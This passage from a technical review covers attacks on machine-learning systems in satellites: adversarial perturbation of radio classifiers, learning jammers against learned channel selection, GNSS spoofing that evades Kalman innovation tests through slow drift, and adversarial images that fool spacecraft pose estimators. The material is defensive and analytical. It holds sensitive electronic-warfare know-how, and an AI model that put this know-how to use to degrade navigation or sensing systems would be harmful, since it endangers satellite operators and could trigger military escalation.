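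Timing also affects how well an attack works. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on classifiers that recognise individual transmitters. Perturbations worked better when they lined up with the signal, but the researchers added them to recorded signals by computer instead of transmitting them. Attacks can be less effective under realistic limits. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) covers systems that recognise people's movements from Wi-Fi signals. When the researchers allowed only realistic changes to the signal, the success rate of universal attacks fell from 59 to 30 per cent on one dataset and from 72 to 21 per cent on another. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) reports simulations, despite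 its title.

An attacker who can get into the receiver's computers doesn't face these obstacles. In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) built a laboratory mobile network with a classifier that recognises types of interference. They made small changes to the signal data in a shared database, which significantly lowered the classifier's accuracy. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar et al. (2025) attacked a similar classifier on a testbed without knowing its parameters.

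Defenders can train the classifier on altered signals, or clean up the input before classifying it, as in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026). But Sandler and colleagues warn that a defence that stops one attack often fails against a new or modified one.

### Choosing a channel by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information the software has when it makes a choice, such as which channels had interference a moment ago. The action is the channel, beam or power level it chooses. The reward is a number that rates the result, such as 1 if the message got through and 0 if it didn't.

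For each state s and action a, the software estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a). After each attempt it moves its estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The software usually takes the action with the highest Q, but sometimes tries another at random in case it turns out better. If a jammer always moves from channel 3 to channel 4, the software soon learns to avoid channel 4 after interference on channel 3. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

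Designers can use the reward to balance several aims. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each radio chooses a channel and a power level, and its reward is the data it delivers minus a penalty for interfering with its neighbours.

*A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Anti-Jamming Spectrum-Access Method in LEO Satellites* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated low-orbit network. Satellites at 550 km serve ten users on the ground, while a jamming satellite in geostationary orbit interferes with one of four channels at a time. The jammer's beam is a thousand times more powerful (30 dB), which offsets most of the 36 dB it loses by being farther away.

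The state consists of the jamming each user experiences, the interference from other beams, and each user's "satisfaction", a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the data rate approaches and passes what the user needs. The action is the choice of channel for each user, and the reward is the sum of the satisfaction scores.

Training takes place on the ground, using information about every user. Training in orbit would mean gathering all the satellites' observations and actions in one place, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counteracts Delayed CSI in Multi-Satellite Systems* (2026) rejects that approach because of the traffic it would create between satellites. Cao and colleagues train the agents, one for each user, so that their separate estimates add up to the total:

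Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₁₀

Because the total is a sum, the agents maximise it when each picks its own best action. With the trained networks on board, the satellites can choose channels from local observations without communicating with each other. The sum is an approximation, since a channel's value to one user depends on who else is using it. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) describes the same division between central training and local execution for groups of spacecraft that fly in formation or pursue one another.

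Performance levelled off after about 200 rounds of training. The paper lists 50 channel choices from the start of training, 19 of which matched the jammer's channel, and 50 from the end, none of which did. Satisfaction reached about 97 per cent of the level in a fully centralised system, where the satellites constantly share everything they know. Agents that learned separately did worse, and random choice did worst. The 97 per cent compares two methods and is not the share of transmissions that got through.

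The jammer was also easy to counter. It either moved between channels with fixed probabilities or swept through them in order, and it never learned. If it had picked one of the four channels at random each time, the satellites would have lost a quarter of their transmissions regardless of their training, unless they could detect the jamming before they transmitted.

### Ten channels, two of them jammed

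Suppose a link has ten channels and the jammer can block two at a time. If the sender picks a channel at random for each transmission, 80 per cent of transmissions get through on average. If the jammer can fully predict the sender's pattern, it blocks every transmission.

The sender cannot guarantee that more than 80 per cent of its transmissions get through, however it chooses channels. If the jammer knows the probability that the sender will use each channel, but not the individual choices, its best reply is to block the two channels the sender uses most. The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the two largest add up to at least 0.2, and to exactly 0.2 only when all ten are equal. The jammer, in turn, can stop 20 per cent of transmissions whatever the sender does by blocking two channels at random. Game theorists call this kind of randomised choice a mixed strategy.

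Conventional frequency hopping is already unpredictable, even to a jammer that learns, if the secret channel order is properly designed. Learning software weakens this protection when it starts to use some channels more often than others, because that creates a pattern the jammer can learn.

### Jammers that learn

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a contest in which both the jammer and the user learn. Only two of 16 channels worked at a time, and the user's software had learned how the working pair changed. It found a working channel about 95 per cent of the time, or just over 85 per cent when it made one choice in ten at random to keep exploring.

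The jammer could block one channel at a time and began with no knowledge of the user's software. It monitored the user's transmissions until it had learned their pattern, then started jamming. When the user's software began to adapt, the jammer stopped, let the software return to its earlier pattern, and retrained for 200 time slots before attacking again. The user's success rate fell to about 14 per cent on average. Choosing channels at random with no jamming would have succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, so the attack cancelled nearly all the benefit of learning. A jammer that transmitted at most 30 per cent of the time still limited the user's success rate to 34.6 per cent. The user kept learning throughout, so retraining alone did not protect it.

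| Defence | User's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| More random choices, adjusted to recent success | 39% |
| Switching between two policies with few moves in common | 52% |
| Predicting the jammer with an imitation of it | about 90% |

In the most successful defence, the user trained its own copy of the jammer. Whenever the copy picked the channel that the user was about to take, the user instead chose at random, with fixed probabilities that favoured the other channels. The copy and the real jammer picked the same channel 82 per cent of the time. This worked because both used the same kind of learning method, and a real enemy might use a different one. The simulation also favoured the jammer by letting it know whether it had hit the user and whether the transmission had failed. Someone jamming a satellite's downlink may not get that feedback. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar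 (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, found that a jammer that listens first also significantly degrades software that controls power as well as channels.

According to *Enhanced Radar Anti-Jamming With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, most learned anti-jamming methods for radar ignore the jammer's ability to learn. A defence may also be of little use if it is still learning when the jammer changes its strategy. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) tries to solve this problem by also training the software to forecast activity across the spectrum.

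Two studies of satellite networks include intelligent jammers. In *Combating AI-Based Jamming in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026), the jammer's software positions drones and sets their power, and the proposed defence cuts the jammer's success rate by a third compared with another learning method. In the simulations in *Dual Intelligence*, the proposed method has nearly 50 per cent fewer cases of interference than standard methods. Both figures are relative, so neither shows how well the link works. A cut of a third could be from 60 to 40 per cent or from 3 to 2 per cent.

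### The price of being unpredictable

Random hopping reduces how much data a link can carry even when it works. In the ten-channel example, error-correcting codes have to fill in the missing fifth of the transmissions, so the link carries at most 80 per cent of its normal data.

The sender loses more when some channels are better than others. Suppose five of the ten carry 10 megabits per second and the other five carry 4. Without a jammer, the sender would stay on a good channel and get 10. If the sender picks at random from all ten and the jammer blocks two good ones, it averages 5. If it picks at random from only the good five, it averages 6, even though the jammer now blocks two of the five channels in use. In this example, the sender does best by learning which channels are good and then choosing among them at random.

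*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) measured this tradeoff on a simulated link with 12 channels, one of them jammed at a time. A sender choosing channels at random would lose 8.3 per cent of its transmissions to jamming. An existing learning method delivered 3.24 megabits per second, but the jammer hit 17.2 per cent of its transmissions, about twice the random rate. Chen and Zhou's method also took each channel's risk into account, which lowered the hits to 13.4 per cent at the same data rate. With a limit on the risk, hits fell to 10.8 per cent and the link kept about 96 per cent of its data rate. Getting close to the random rate slowed the link more. Tightening the limit until hits fell from 12.4 to 8.5 per cent reduced the data rate from 3.21 to 2.66 megabits per second, a loss of 17 per cent.

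The sender in this simulation knows how likely the jammer is to attack each channel, but not which one it will pick. A real sender would have to estimate those probabilities. According to Chen and Zhou's analysis, errors of up to five percentage points in the estimates can push the hit rate as much as five points above the limit.

Random hopping fails against a jammer that can detect a transmission and respond before it ends. If each hop lasts a millisecond, a jammer 5 km from the sender receives the signal after about 17 microseconds, so its success depends mostly on the speed of its electronics. A jammer in geostationary orbit would receive a signal from the ground after about 120 milliseconds, when the sender would already have changed frequency many times. Slow software can also make a jammer respond too late. In the laboratory mobile network described in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial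 Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), collecting, forwarding and storing the signal data for one interference classifier took about half a second.

Against jammers that do react in time, a sender can vary its power and modulation as well as its channel. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained a sender to do this, and it sustained high data rates as the jammer changed its behaviour. Lower power can help because such a jammer responds only to signals above a certain strength, but a weaker signal also carries less data.

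### From simulation to the field

The public evidence for learned anti-jamming on satellites comes from simulations and ground tests. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues, 2026) describes learned anti-jamming as experimental and reports that no satellite has yet used learned beam hopping, in which software decides where a satellite's beams point at each moment. Military equipment may be further along, but armed forces seldom publish how their radios and jammers choose frequencies.

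| Study | What it tested | Setting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandler and colleagues | Misleading a modulation classifier | Real radios, up to 16 feet apart | Clocks joined by cable, strong signals |
| Sapavath and colleagues | Misleading an interference classifier | Laboratory mobile network | Altered stored data, not the radio signal |
| Cao and colleagues | Choosing channels for low-orbit satellites | Simulation | Jammer did not learn |
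| Wang and colleagues | A learning jammer against a learning user | Simulation | Jammer could see whether it had succeeded |
| Chen and Zhou | Limiting the risk of jamming | Simulation | Sender knew the jammer's probabilities |

*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports a hardware test using recorded signals from the Iridium satellite network and a device that imitates radio conditions between space and the ground. The test attacked transmitter fingerprinting, not modulation classifiers or frequency hopping. None of these results gives a success rate for a military link. The percentages from the simulations depend largely on the researchers' assumptions about how the jammer behaves, what each side can observe and how quickly it can respond.

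A working system would probably use a learned policy for only part of the decision. According to *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), operational systems often combine learned modules, which make quick suggestions, with conventional software that enforces hard limits. In an anti-jam radio, the learned part could rank the channels and a secret random sequence could choose among the best ones. A jammer that worked out the ranking could then narrow down the likely channels but could not predict which one the sender would use next.

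## Navigation in orbit under false signals and misleading images

A satellite can fly for a while without orders, but its software constantly needs its position, the time and its attitude (the direction it points). Most satellites in low orbit get their position and the time from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, Galileo and BeiDou. These signals are faint, and ground-based jammers can reach the satellites that use them. An error in a satellite's position can put its images in the wrong place on the map. A satellite that approaches another spacecraft must also locate that craft, often from camera images, and an error there can cause a collision.

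### How a satellite finds its position and attitude

A GNSS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four navigation satellites and solves for three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Attitude usually comes from a star tracker, a camera whose software compares the stars in view with a catalogue. Gyroscopes fill the gaps between star-tracker readings by measuring how fast the satellite is turning, but their errors add up. A gyroscope that drifts by 1° an hour is off by about 0.08° after five minutes, enough to move the centre of a picture taken from 500 km by some 700 m. An orbit model uses gravity and air drag to calculate where the satellite should be, without any measurement.

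A Kalman filter is a program that combines these sources according to how accurate each one is. It first predicts the next position from the orbit model, then compares the prediction with a new measurement and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. For a single coordinate, with prediction p and measurement z, the difference between them is called the innovation:

ν = z − p

The new estimate is p + Kν, where K depends on the typical errors of the prediction (σₚ) and of the measurement (σ_z):

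K = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ_z²)

If the prediction is typically off by 3 m and the measurement by 4 m, K is 9/25, or 0.36, so the estimate moves 36 per cent of the way to the measurement.

With the same numbers, the typical size of an innovation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m. An innovation test rejects any measurement that differs from the prediction by more than a set multiple of this size, often three, which gives a limit of 15 m here. About one genuine measurement in 370 fails the test by chance. A false signal that suddenly shifts the measured position by 500 m also fails, and the filter then relies on the orbit model alone. When the filter checks several coordinates together, ν becomes a list of differences and S a table of their expected sizes and correlations. The filter rejects the measurement if νᵀS⁻¹ν exceeds a threshold. For three coordinates, the threshold is 16.3 if one genuine measurement in a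 thousand is allowed to fail.

### Why a slow error is harder to catch

Suppose that false signals shift the measured position by 1 m more each second, and the filter updates once a second. The estimate follows slightly behind the false measurements, and the innovation settles at 1/0.36, or about 2.8 m, far below the 15 m limit. After five minutes the estimate is almost 300 m off, yet every measurement has passed the test, because the test compares each one with a prediction that earlier false measurements have already shifted.

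The remedy is to average many innovations. Genuine errors fall on both sides of zero, so the average of 100 innovations should be within about half a metre of zero. An average of 2.8 m is very unlikely to arise by chance. *Analysis of GNSS Spaceborne Resilience* (Prechtl, 2023), a study for the European Space Agency, lists drift monitoring alongside checks for sudden steps and checks on the filter's internal values. Prechtl considers such checks fairly easy to add and recommends that designers of future receivers give them more attention.

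Satellites also have an advantage over cars and drones because their motion is more predictable. Lower satellites circle faster, so one that gains 1 m every second on its predicted position must be in an orbit about 600 m lower. It cannot have dropped that far in five minutes without firing its thrusters. A filter that gives its orbit model a lot of weight will therefore resist the false drift, but it will also be slow to adjust to a real change, such as the increase in drag when a solar storm thickens the upper atmosphere.

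All of this assumes that sensor data reach the filter unaltered. But in *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) showed in a NASA simulator that a compromised component can forge star-tracker data.

### What a wrong clock does

If the clock of a satellite moving at 7.6 km per second is wrong by one millisecond, the orbit model calculates the position for the wrong moment, giving a position error of 7.6 m. A clock error of one second gives a position error of 7.6 km. A wrong time stamp shifts an image on the map in the same way, so an analyst could place a ship in the wrong berth or a vehicle in the wrong field even if the image has no other faults.

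Tasks vary widely in the precision they need. Prechtl's study compares tasks in low orbit using a risk score, which multiplies three ratings from 1 to 10: how much the task depends on GNSS, how exposed the satellite is to interference, and how serious a failure would be.

| Task in low orbit | Typical accuracy | Tolerable error | Risk score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude and orbit control | 1–2 m | 10–20 m | 125 |
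| Rendezvous or formation flying | under 1 m | 1 m | 180 |
| Keeping exact time | under 10 nanoseconds | 20 nanoseconds | 315 |
| Precise orbit calculation on board | under 5 cm | 10 cm | 504 |

These scores are expert judgements, but they help to show how a short loss of GNSS would affect a satellite. If the satellite's estimate of its forward speed is wrong by 1 cm per second when the signal disappears, its position estimate will be off by about 3 m after five minutes and 170 m after a full orbit, even with an otherwise perfect orbit model. A five-minute loss is tolerable for ordinary control but too long for rendezvous.

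A satellite loses exact time sooner than it loses an accurate position. A clock that runs fast by one part in a billion gains 300 nanoseconds in five minutes. That shifts the assumed position by only about 2 mm, but it is 15 times the timing error that Prechtl considers tolerable. A reconnaissance satellite's position can therefore still be accurate enough for taking pictures when its clock is no longer accurate enough for tasks that depend on exact time.

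### Jamming and spoofing receivers in the laboratory

Prechtl's project also tested receivers built for space in a laboratory with simulated signals. As the jamming grew stronger, one receiver became less accurate and then lost the signals, but it generally recovered soon after the jamming stopped. False signals that were not synchronised with the real ones had the same effect as jamming, and the calculated position did not follow them.

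Perfectly synchronised spoofing went undetected. The filtered position did not follow the false path exactly, so the filter weakened the attack but did not stop it. Such synchronisation would be much harder in the field than in a laboratory, where the same team controls the real and the false signals. An attacker on the ground would have to match signals arriving at a receiver moving at orbital speed, and would have at most about 12 minutes before the satellite went below the horizon. The satellite's predictable orbit helps the attacker too, because anyone who tracks the satellite can calculate where it will be.

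A satellite's exposure to jammers on the ground also depends on where its navigation antenna points. A low-orbit satellite usually receives GNSS signals from above, so its antenna faces away from those jammers. Prechtl found that a loss of about 5 dB hardly affects a filtered position estimate in low orbit. A geostationary satellite is above the navigation satellites, so its antenna points towards the Earth and any jammers there. The GNSS signals it receives are already weak, and it has less than 2 dB to spare.

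### GNSS interference measured in orbit

Jamming aimed at drones and aircraft can also reach orbit. Murrian, Narula and colleagues (2020), in *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring*, studied data from a GPS receiver on the International Space Station between March 2017 and June 2020. A transmitter in Syria, 1,340 km away, cut the receiver's signal-to-noise ratio by about 6 dB, or a factor of four. By measuring how the signal's frequency changed as the station flew past, the team located the transmitter to within about 220 m, at a Russian-operated air base. It imitated GPS codes but sent no navigation data, so it could jam receivers but not give them a false position.

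The receiver never lost track of the real signals, because it could separate them from the false ones by their timing and frequency. A receiver that has just been switched on lacks that information and may find two equally plausible positions. Murrian and colleagues judged that the Syrian transmitter could at least partly prevent such a cold start at distances of up to about 1,600 km. A satellite that restarts its receiver over a conflict zone after a fault is therefore more vulnerable than one already tracking the signals.

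Interference has increased since then. In radio occultation, a technique used by weather satellites, a receiver pointed towards the horizon measures how the atmosphere bends GNSS signals. Parra Ortega (2024), in *Assessing the impact of Radio Frequency Interference on GNSS Radio Occultation Measurements*, calculated when Europe's Metop satellites should have made these measurements and compared the results with the data they returned. Missed and degraded measurements clearly rose between 2021 and 2024, especially over Eastern Europe. The effect varied across other missions, and Parra Ortega notes that factors besides jamming may have contributed. Antennas pointed towards the horizon also pick up more signals from the ground than those pointed upwards.

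Yizengaw's *The Impact and Sources of Radio Frequency Interference on GNSS Signals* uses data from the six COSMIC-2 satellites, which orbit near the equator, and finds frequent interference near conflict zones. It classifies two stretches of one pass over the Philippine Sea as spoofing because the signals were disturbed but faded much less than under jamming. That pattern alone does not show whether the satellite calculated a wrong position.

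By 2025, small satellites belonging to the Aerospace Corporation, a US research centre, were recording a "giant hole" in GPS reception above the Ukraine region, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS Jamming Extends to Low-Earth Orbit as Pentagon Races to Bolster Constellation*. The effect reached up to about 1,900 km but lasted only a few minutes on each pass.

The largest reported losses come from Pulsar-0, an experimental navigation satellite at 500 km. *'It's quite a bit more than we expected'* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that its GPS signal fell from the usual 40 dB to as little as 10, a factor of a thousand, and that some disruption stretched from France to the borders of Pakistan. Kaz Gunning, a co-founder of its operator, Xona Space Systems, said a satellite loses GPS as soon as it passes over these regions and may then be unable to position itself to take a picture or point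 its antenna at a ground station. Xona sells an alternative to GPS, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But a 30 dB loss is far beyond the 5 dB that Prechtl considers manageable, and Gunning's description fits any satellite that relies directly on its GPS readings. A satellite with a good filter could coast through the few minutes of a pass with an error of some metres.

Receivers can also use a model of the satellite's predictable orbit to help them follow the signals. *Adaptive Orbit-Aided Vector Tracking for Orbit Determination of LEO Satellites* (2026) describes such a design, with simulated tests at 422 km that include a complete 100-second outage. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (2026) reports experiments in low orbit that use several antennas on one satellite to locate jammers and cancel their signals. Encryption makes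 spoofing much harder, and the newest GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted military signal. For other satellites, Prechtl prefers authentication, which lets a receiver verify that a signal is genuine, because building a tamper-proof decryption unit for space would be complicated.

### Interference from above

An antenna that faces the sky gives little protection against a transmitter in a higher orbit. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys (2026), in *Chasing Lightning*, examined data from 165 ground reference stations and found bursts of interference that hit GPS receivers across Europe, Greenland and Canada in the same second. No transmitter on the ground or on an aircraft could have reached all those receivers. On 75 days since 2019, at least one station lost 5 dB or more, and some losses reached 10 dB. Each burst lasted less than ten seconds.

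The researchers traced the interference to a group of Russian early-warning satellites by comparing when it reached different stations and how strong it was at each. These satellites fly in Molniya orbits, long ellipses that keep them high over the northern hemisphere for much of the day. Most of the strong bursts came during business hours on working days, which suggests that people were involved but does not show that they meant to jam GPS. Radionavigation Lab's *Russian Satellites Caught Jamming GPS in Europe* (2026) adds that US Air Force officials confirmed the finding and that the bursts have caused no major disruption.

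The measurements come from receivers on the ground. A satellite orbiting below such a source at an altitude of 500 km would get almost the same interference, because it would be hardly any closer to a transmitter tens of thousands of kilometres away, and its GNSS antenna would face the source. A ten-second gap in GNSS reception would barely affect its position estimate. A transmitter that stayed on for hours would be more serious, since it could interfere with receivers across a continent and on the satellites above it at the same time.

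### The Starlink terminal tests

The best-documented public spoofing tests on a satellite internet service targeted its ground equipment. *Assessing the Resilience of Modern Satellite Internet Services Against GPS Spoofing Attacks* (Hägglund, Gaba and Gurtov, 2026) reports 63 live tests on one Starlink terminal, which uses GPS to find its location. Eleven were baselines without spoofing. In the other 52, a small transmitter sent false GPS signals indicating a position between 500 m and 50 km from the terminal's true one, or out in the Baltic Sea. The terminal had connected to Starlink before the spoofing began in every case.

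Service hardly changed, with average download speeds moving by at most 10 megabits per second however far away the false location was. The Baltic tests were the most revealing, because the team's subscription did not cover the sea and the terminal should have lost its connection if it had accepted the false location. Instead it completed all three downloads, which were on average the fastest of the longer tests.

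The team could not directly check whether the terminal had accepted the false signals, so it relied on a nearby handheld GPS receiver, which showed the false position only within 20 cm of the transmitter. The terminal may have detected the spoofing, checked its location using other navigation systems or the Starlink satellites, or never locked on to the false signals. Vanlyssel and colleagues attribute the result to cross-checks among satellites, but Hägglund and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation.

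The result seems to conflict with the data from Iran, where false GPS signals probably caused some of the packet loss on Starlink terminals. But a test with one small transmitter is weak evidence of what a government can do, and the software may have differed between the two cases. Neither case shows how a Starlink satellite would respond, because its receiver moves at orbital speed and is hundreds of kilometres from a spoofer on the ground.

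### Working out another spacecraft's pose from one image

GNSS is of little use for approaching a satellite that doesn't share its position. The approaching craft has to measure the other satellite's pose, which consists of three numbers for relative position and three for attitude. A single camera is attractive for this on small satellites because it is light and uses little power.

Sharma and D'Amico (2019), in *Pose Estimation for Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Rendezvous Using Neural Networks*, introduced one of the early learned methods, the Spacecraft Pose Network. It needs a 3D model of the target and works in three steps:

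1. One part of the network draws a box around the spacecraft in the image.
2. Two other parts estimate its attitude. They pick the five closest matches from 1,000 preset rotations and calculate a weighted average of them.
3. A conventional program then finds the position at which the 3D model, turned to that attitude, would fit tightly inside the box.

The third step starts from a rough distance based on apparent size:

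distance = f × L / l

Here L is the true length of the spacecraft, and l is its length in the image and f the camera's focal length, both in pixels. The study's camera has an f of about 3,000, so a craft 1 m long that covers 300 pixels is 10 m away. If the box is 15 pixels too short, the distance comes out as 10.5 m. At 30 m the craft covers only 100 pixels, and the same 15-pixel error gives 35 m. This is why a single camera measures distance much less accurately than sideways position. On synthetic test images, the average error was about 5 cm in each sideways direction but 78 cm in distance.

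Few labelled photographs of spacecraft exist, so Sharma and D'Amico created a dataset called SPEED. It has 15,000 computer-generated images of a satellite named Tango, half of them with real pictures of the Earth in the background, and 300 photographs of a full-size mock-up lit by lamps that imitated direct sunlight and light reflected from the Earth. They trained the network only on the computer-generated images.

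| Average error | Synthetic images | Photographs of the mock-up |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 8.4° | 18.2° |
| Distance | 0.78 m | 0.19 m |
| Overlap between predicted and true box (1 is perfect) | 0.858 | 0.860 |

The network could still find the spacecraft, but its error in estimating the craft's attitude, or which way it was facing, more than doubled. Its distance estimates improved only because the photographs showed the craft from much closer. An 18° attitude error would misplace the tip of a solar panel 5 m from the satellite's centre by about 1.6 m, which is more than Prechtl's tolerance for a rendezvous.

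This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training conditions and its conditions in use. Sharma and D'Amico attribute it partly to the network learning details specific to the synthetic images. Space also has no air to scatter light, so one side of a spacecraft can be glaringly bright while the other is black. The network worked in strong shadow as long as one side was lit, but box detection tended to fail in eclipse. It also tended to fail closer than about 5 m, where the craft no longer fitted in the picture and an error is most dangerous.

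The network did give some warning, because the highest probabilities it assigned to its preset rotations were lower on the photographs. Sharma and D'Amico suggest using these probabilities to reject doubtful estimates. Their results are from 2019. Later papers report networks with smaller errors, but often on other datasets, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### Attacking a pose estimator and detecting the attack

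In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of deliberately altering the images. They trained a network on computer-generated images of approaches to the satellite Jason-1, from 60 m to 10 m away. On unaltered images, its average error was 0.49 m in position and 0.68° in attitude.

The white-box attack calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changed every pixel in that direction by the same amount. A strength of 0.05 means a change of 5 per cent of the full brightness range. The researchers simulated an approach that should have ended 10 m from the target, give or take 1 m, and altered between 5 and 20 consecutive frames.

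They concluded that attacks lasting 15 frames or more within 30 m of the target usually made the approach miss. Their detailed results are less regular. For each attack strength, the table below covers six conditions, which combine three starting distances (30, 20 and 10 m) with two durations (15 and 20 frames). The last column shows how well a separate program detected the attack in laboratory images.

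| Attack strength | Approaches that missed, out of six | Detection accuracy in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 98.4% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90.4% |

Nineteen of the 30 approaches missed. An attack of strength 0.05 always worked, while one twice as strong worked only once, so strength alone does not determine the outcome. The strongest attacks also visibly distort the image.

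The simulation probably makes the attack look more effective than it would be on a real spacecraft. In the paper's guidance rule, each new camera position equals the estimated position minus a step of up to 1 m, so a 5 m error in the estimate makes the simulated camera jump 5 m at once. A real spacecraft cannot do that because its thrusters and momentum limit how it moves. The simulated guidance also had no Kalman filter, and an innovation test could have rejected the sudden errors. An attack designed to shift the estimate gradually might have passed that test, but the study did not try one.

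To detect the attack, the team used SHAP values, which measure how much each of a network's internal features contributes to each of its outputs. The pose network has 1,000 such features and nine outputs, so each image produces 9,000 values. The team trained a second network to use these values to tell altered images from normal ones, with 15,000 examples of each.

The detector was 99.21 per cent accurate on simulated approaches. For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues used a robot arm to move a camera past a one-ninth-scale mock-up of Jason-1, and altered some of the photographs by computer. They report an average accuracy of 96.29 per cent for this test, although the five figures in the table average 97.8. At 96.29 per cent, the detector would misjudge about one frame every second from a camera taking 30 frames a second, so a spacecraft could not abort its approach each time a single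 frame raised an alarm.

The detector did worst on the weakest attack, which never made the simulated approach miss. Weak attacks may matter more in practice, though, because they affected the estimated position more on the laboratory photographs than on the synthetic images. The detector was also trained and tested on the same type of attack, and another type could get past it. Even a correct alarm doesn't give the spacecraft the right pose, a problem that Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

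They also leave open how an attacker without access to the camera's data would carry out the attack physically. But the target's owner controls how it looks, and could change its markings or unfold a panel that is missing from the other side's 3D model. An inspector of a foreign military satellite may not have an accurate model in the first place.

### Inspection and bodyguard satellites

Learned pose estimation has peaceful uses, such as repairing satellites and removing debris. It also suits military proximity operations, in which one satellite approaches, inspects or stays close to another. Inspection satellites photograph foreign craft up close, while bodyguard satellites stay near friendly ones to watch for threats and, in some designs, respond to them.

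Several countries want bodyguard satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report Highlights Global Trend Toward 'Bodyguard' Satellites*, which summarises the Secure World Foundation's 2026 survey. Japan plans to launch a prototype by 2029. India announced that one would fly in 2026, after a neighbouring country's satellite reportedly came within 1 km of an Indian one in 2024. Germany's space security strategy includes bodyguards, and in 2019 France announced plans for laser-armed patrol satellites. France has also joined a European project, with a budget of about $6.5 million over three years, for an autonomous bodyguard that could "counteract with a robot or laser". The article does not describe how any of these planned or prototype satellites would estimate pose.

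Suppose a bodyguard's software estimates the distance to a visitor once a second. If one estimate is 0.5 m too long and the next is 0.5 m too short, a stationary visitor appears to approach at 1 m per second. At 30 m away, it would seem to be half a minute from a collision. The bodyguard might dodge, move in to block the visitor or use its laser. The visitor's operator would see only a sudden move by an armed satellite. How governments interpret close approaches can matter more than what caused them. The opposite error is just as dangerous, because a bodyguard that overestimates the distance may drift into the visitor.

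Unusual movement is already hard to interpret. The same article describes a CSIS study of China's 109 satellites in geostationary orbit. About 86 per cent made no substantial manoeuvres between 2016 and 2025, but the study identified 75 manoeuvres consistent with military or intelligence work, which includes both refuelling and eavesdropping. If a navigation error caused a similar movement, outside observers would have little evidence to distinguish it from a deliberate one.

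### Geometric checks, lidar and abort rules

A geometric check is the cheapest safeguard because it needs only software. The program calculates how the 3D model would look from the estimated pose and rejects the estimate if the model's edges do not match those in the image. It can also check whether successive poses are physically possible, since a satellite that was 30 m away one second ago cannot now be 20 m away unless it is approaching at 10 m per second. These checks catch large and sudden errors, but they are weaker against a target that has changed its appearance, because the pose estimate and the check rely on the same image and 3D model.

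Lidar measures distance independently of the camera, so altering the camera's pixels does not affect it. It times the return of laser pulses, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by only 15 cm. It is most accurate in distance, where a single camera is least accurate, and it works in eclipse. But lidar adds mass and uses power, which is why Sharma and D'Amico favour a single camera for small satellites. A simple laser rangefinder also does not measure attitude. A scanning lidar can map the target's shape, but software still has to match that shape to a model. On a military mission, the target's owner might also mistake the pulses for an attempt to dazzle a sensor or aim a weapon.

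Abort rules limit the damage when the measurements disagree. The most important rule sets a minimum distance that depends on speed. A 100 kg satellite with 1 newton of thrust needs 4.5 m to stop from 0.3 m per second, but 50 m to stop from 1 m per second. If the software takes ten seconds to confirm that something is wrong, these distances rise to 7.5 m and 60 m. A craft approaching at 1 m per second would therefore have to start braking well before it came within 30 m, the distance at which the attacks simulated by Wang and colleagues became most effective.

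A spacecraft that aborts an approach by firing its thrusters may move towards the target if its pose estimate is false. It is safer to plan the approach so that the craft will drift past the target if it does nothing, because drifting requires no further pose estimates. Such an approach is slower and less direct.

An adversary can also exploit a rule that makes a satellite retreat when its camera and lidar disagree, because causing a disagreement is enough to drive the satellite away. An inspection satellite loses little by retreating, because it can try again later. A bodyguard satellite that retreats leaves the satellite it protects alone with the approaching one, which may be what the adversary wants. Designers could instead let the bodyguard satellite hold its distance automatically but require a person's approval before it moves closer or uses a laser. This is practical in geostationary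 orbit, where a ground station can stay in contact all day and a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and back. In low orbit, the bodyguard satellite may be out of contact when the other satellite approaches, unless relay satellites carry the link.

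## Blinding and deceiving optical, radar and radio sensors

A satellite with accurate position data can still record a blank or false image if an adversary sends light or radio waves into its sensor. The U.S. Space Force counts more than 510 ISR-capable Chinese satellites, whose sensors include optical, radar and radio-frequency types, so an adversary who blinds one type still has to deal with the others.

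### How a laser dazzles a camera

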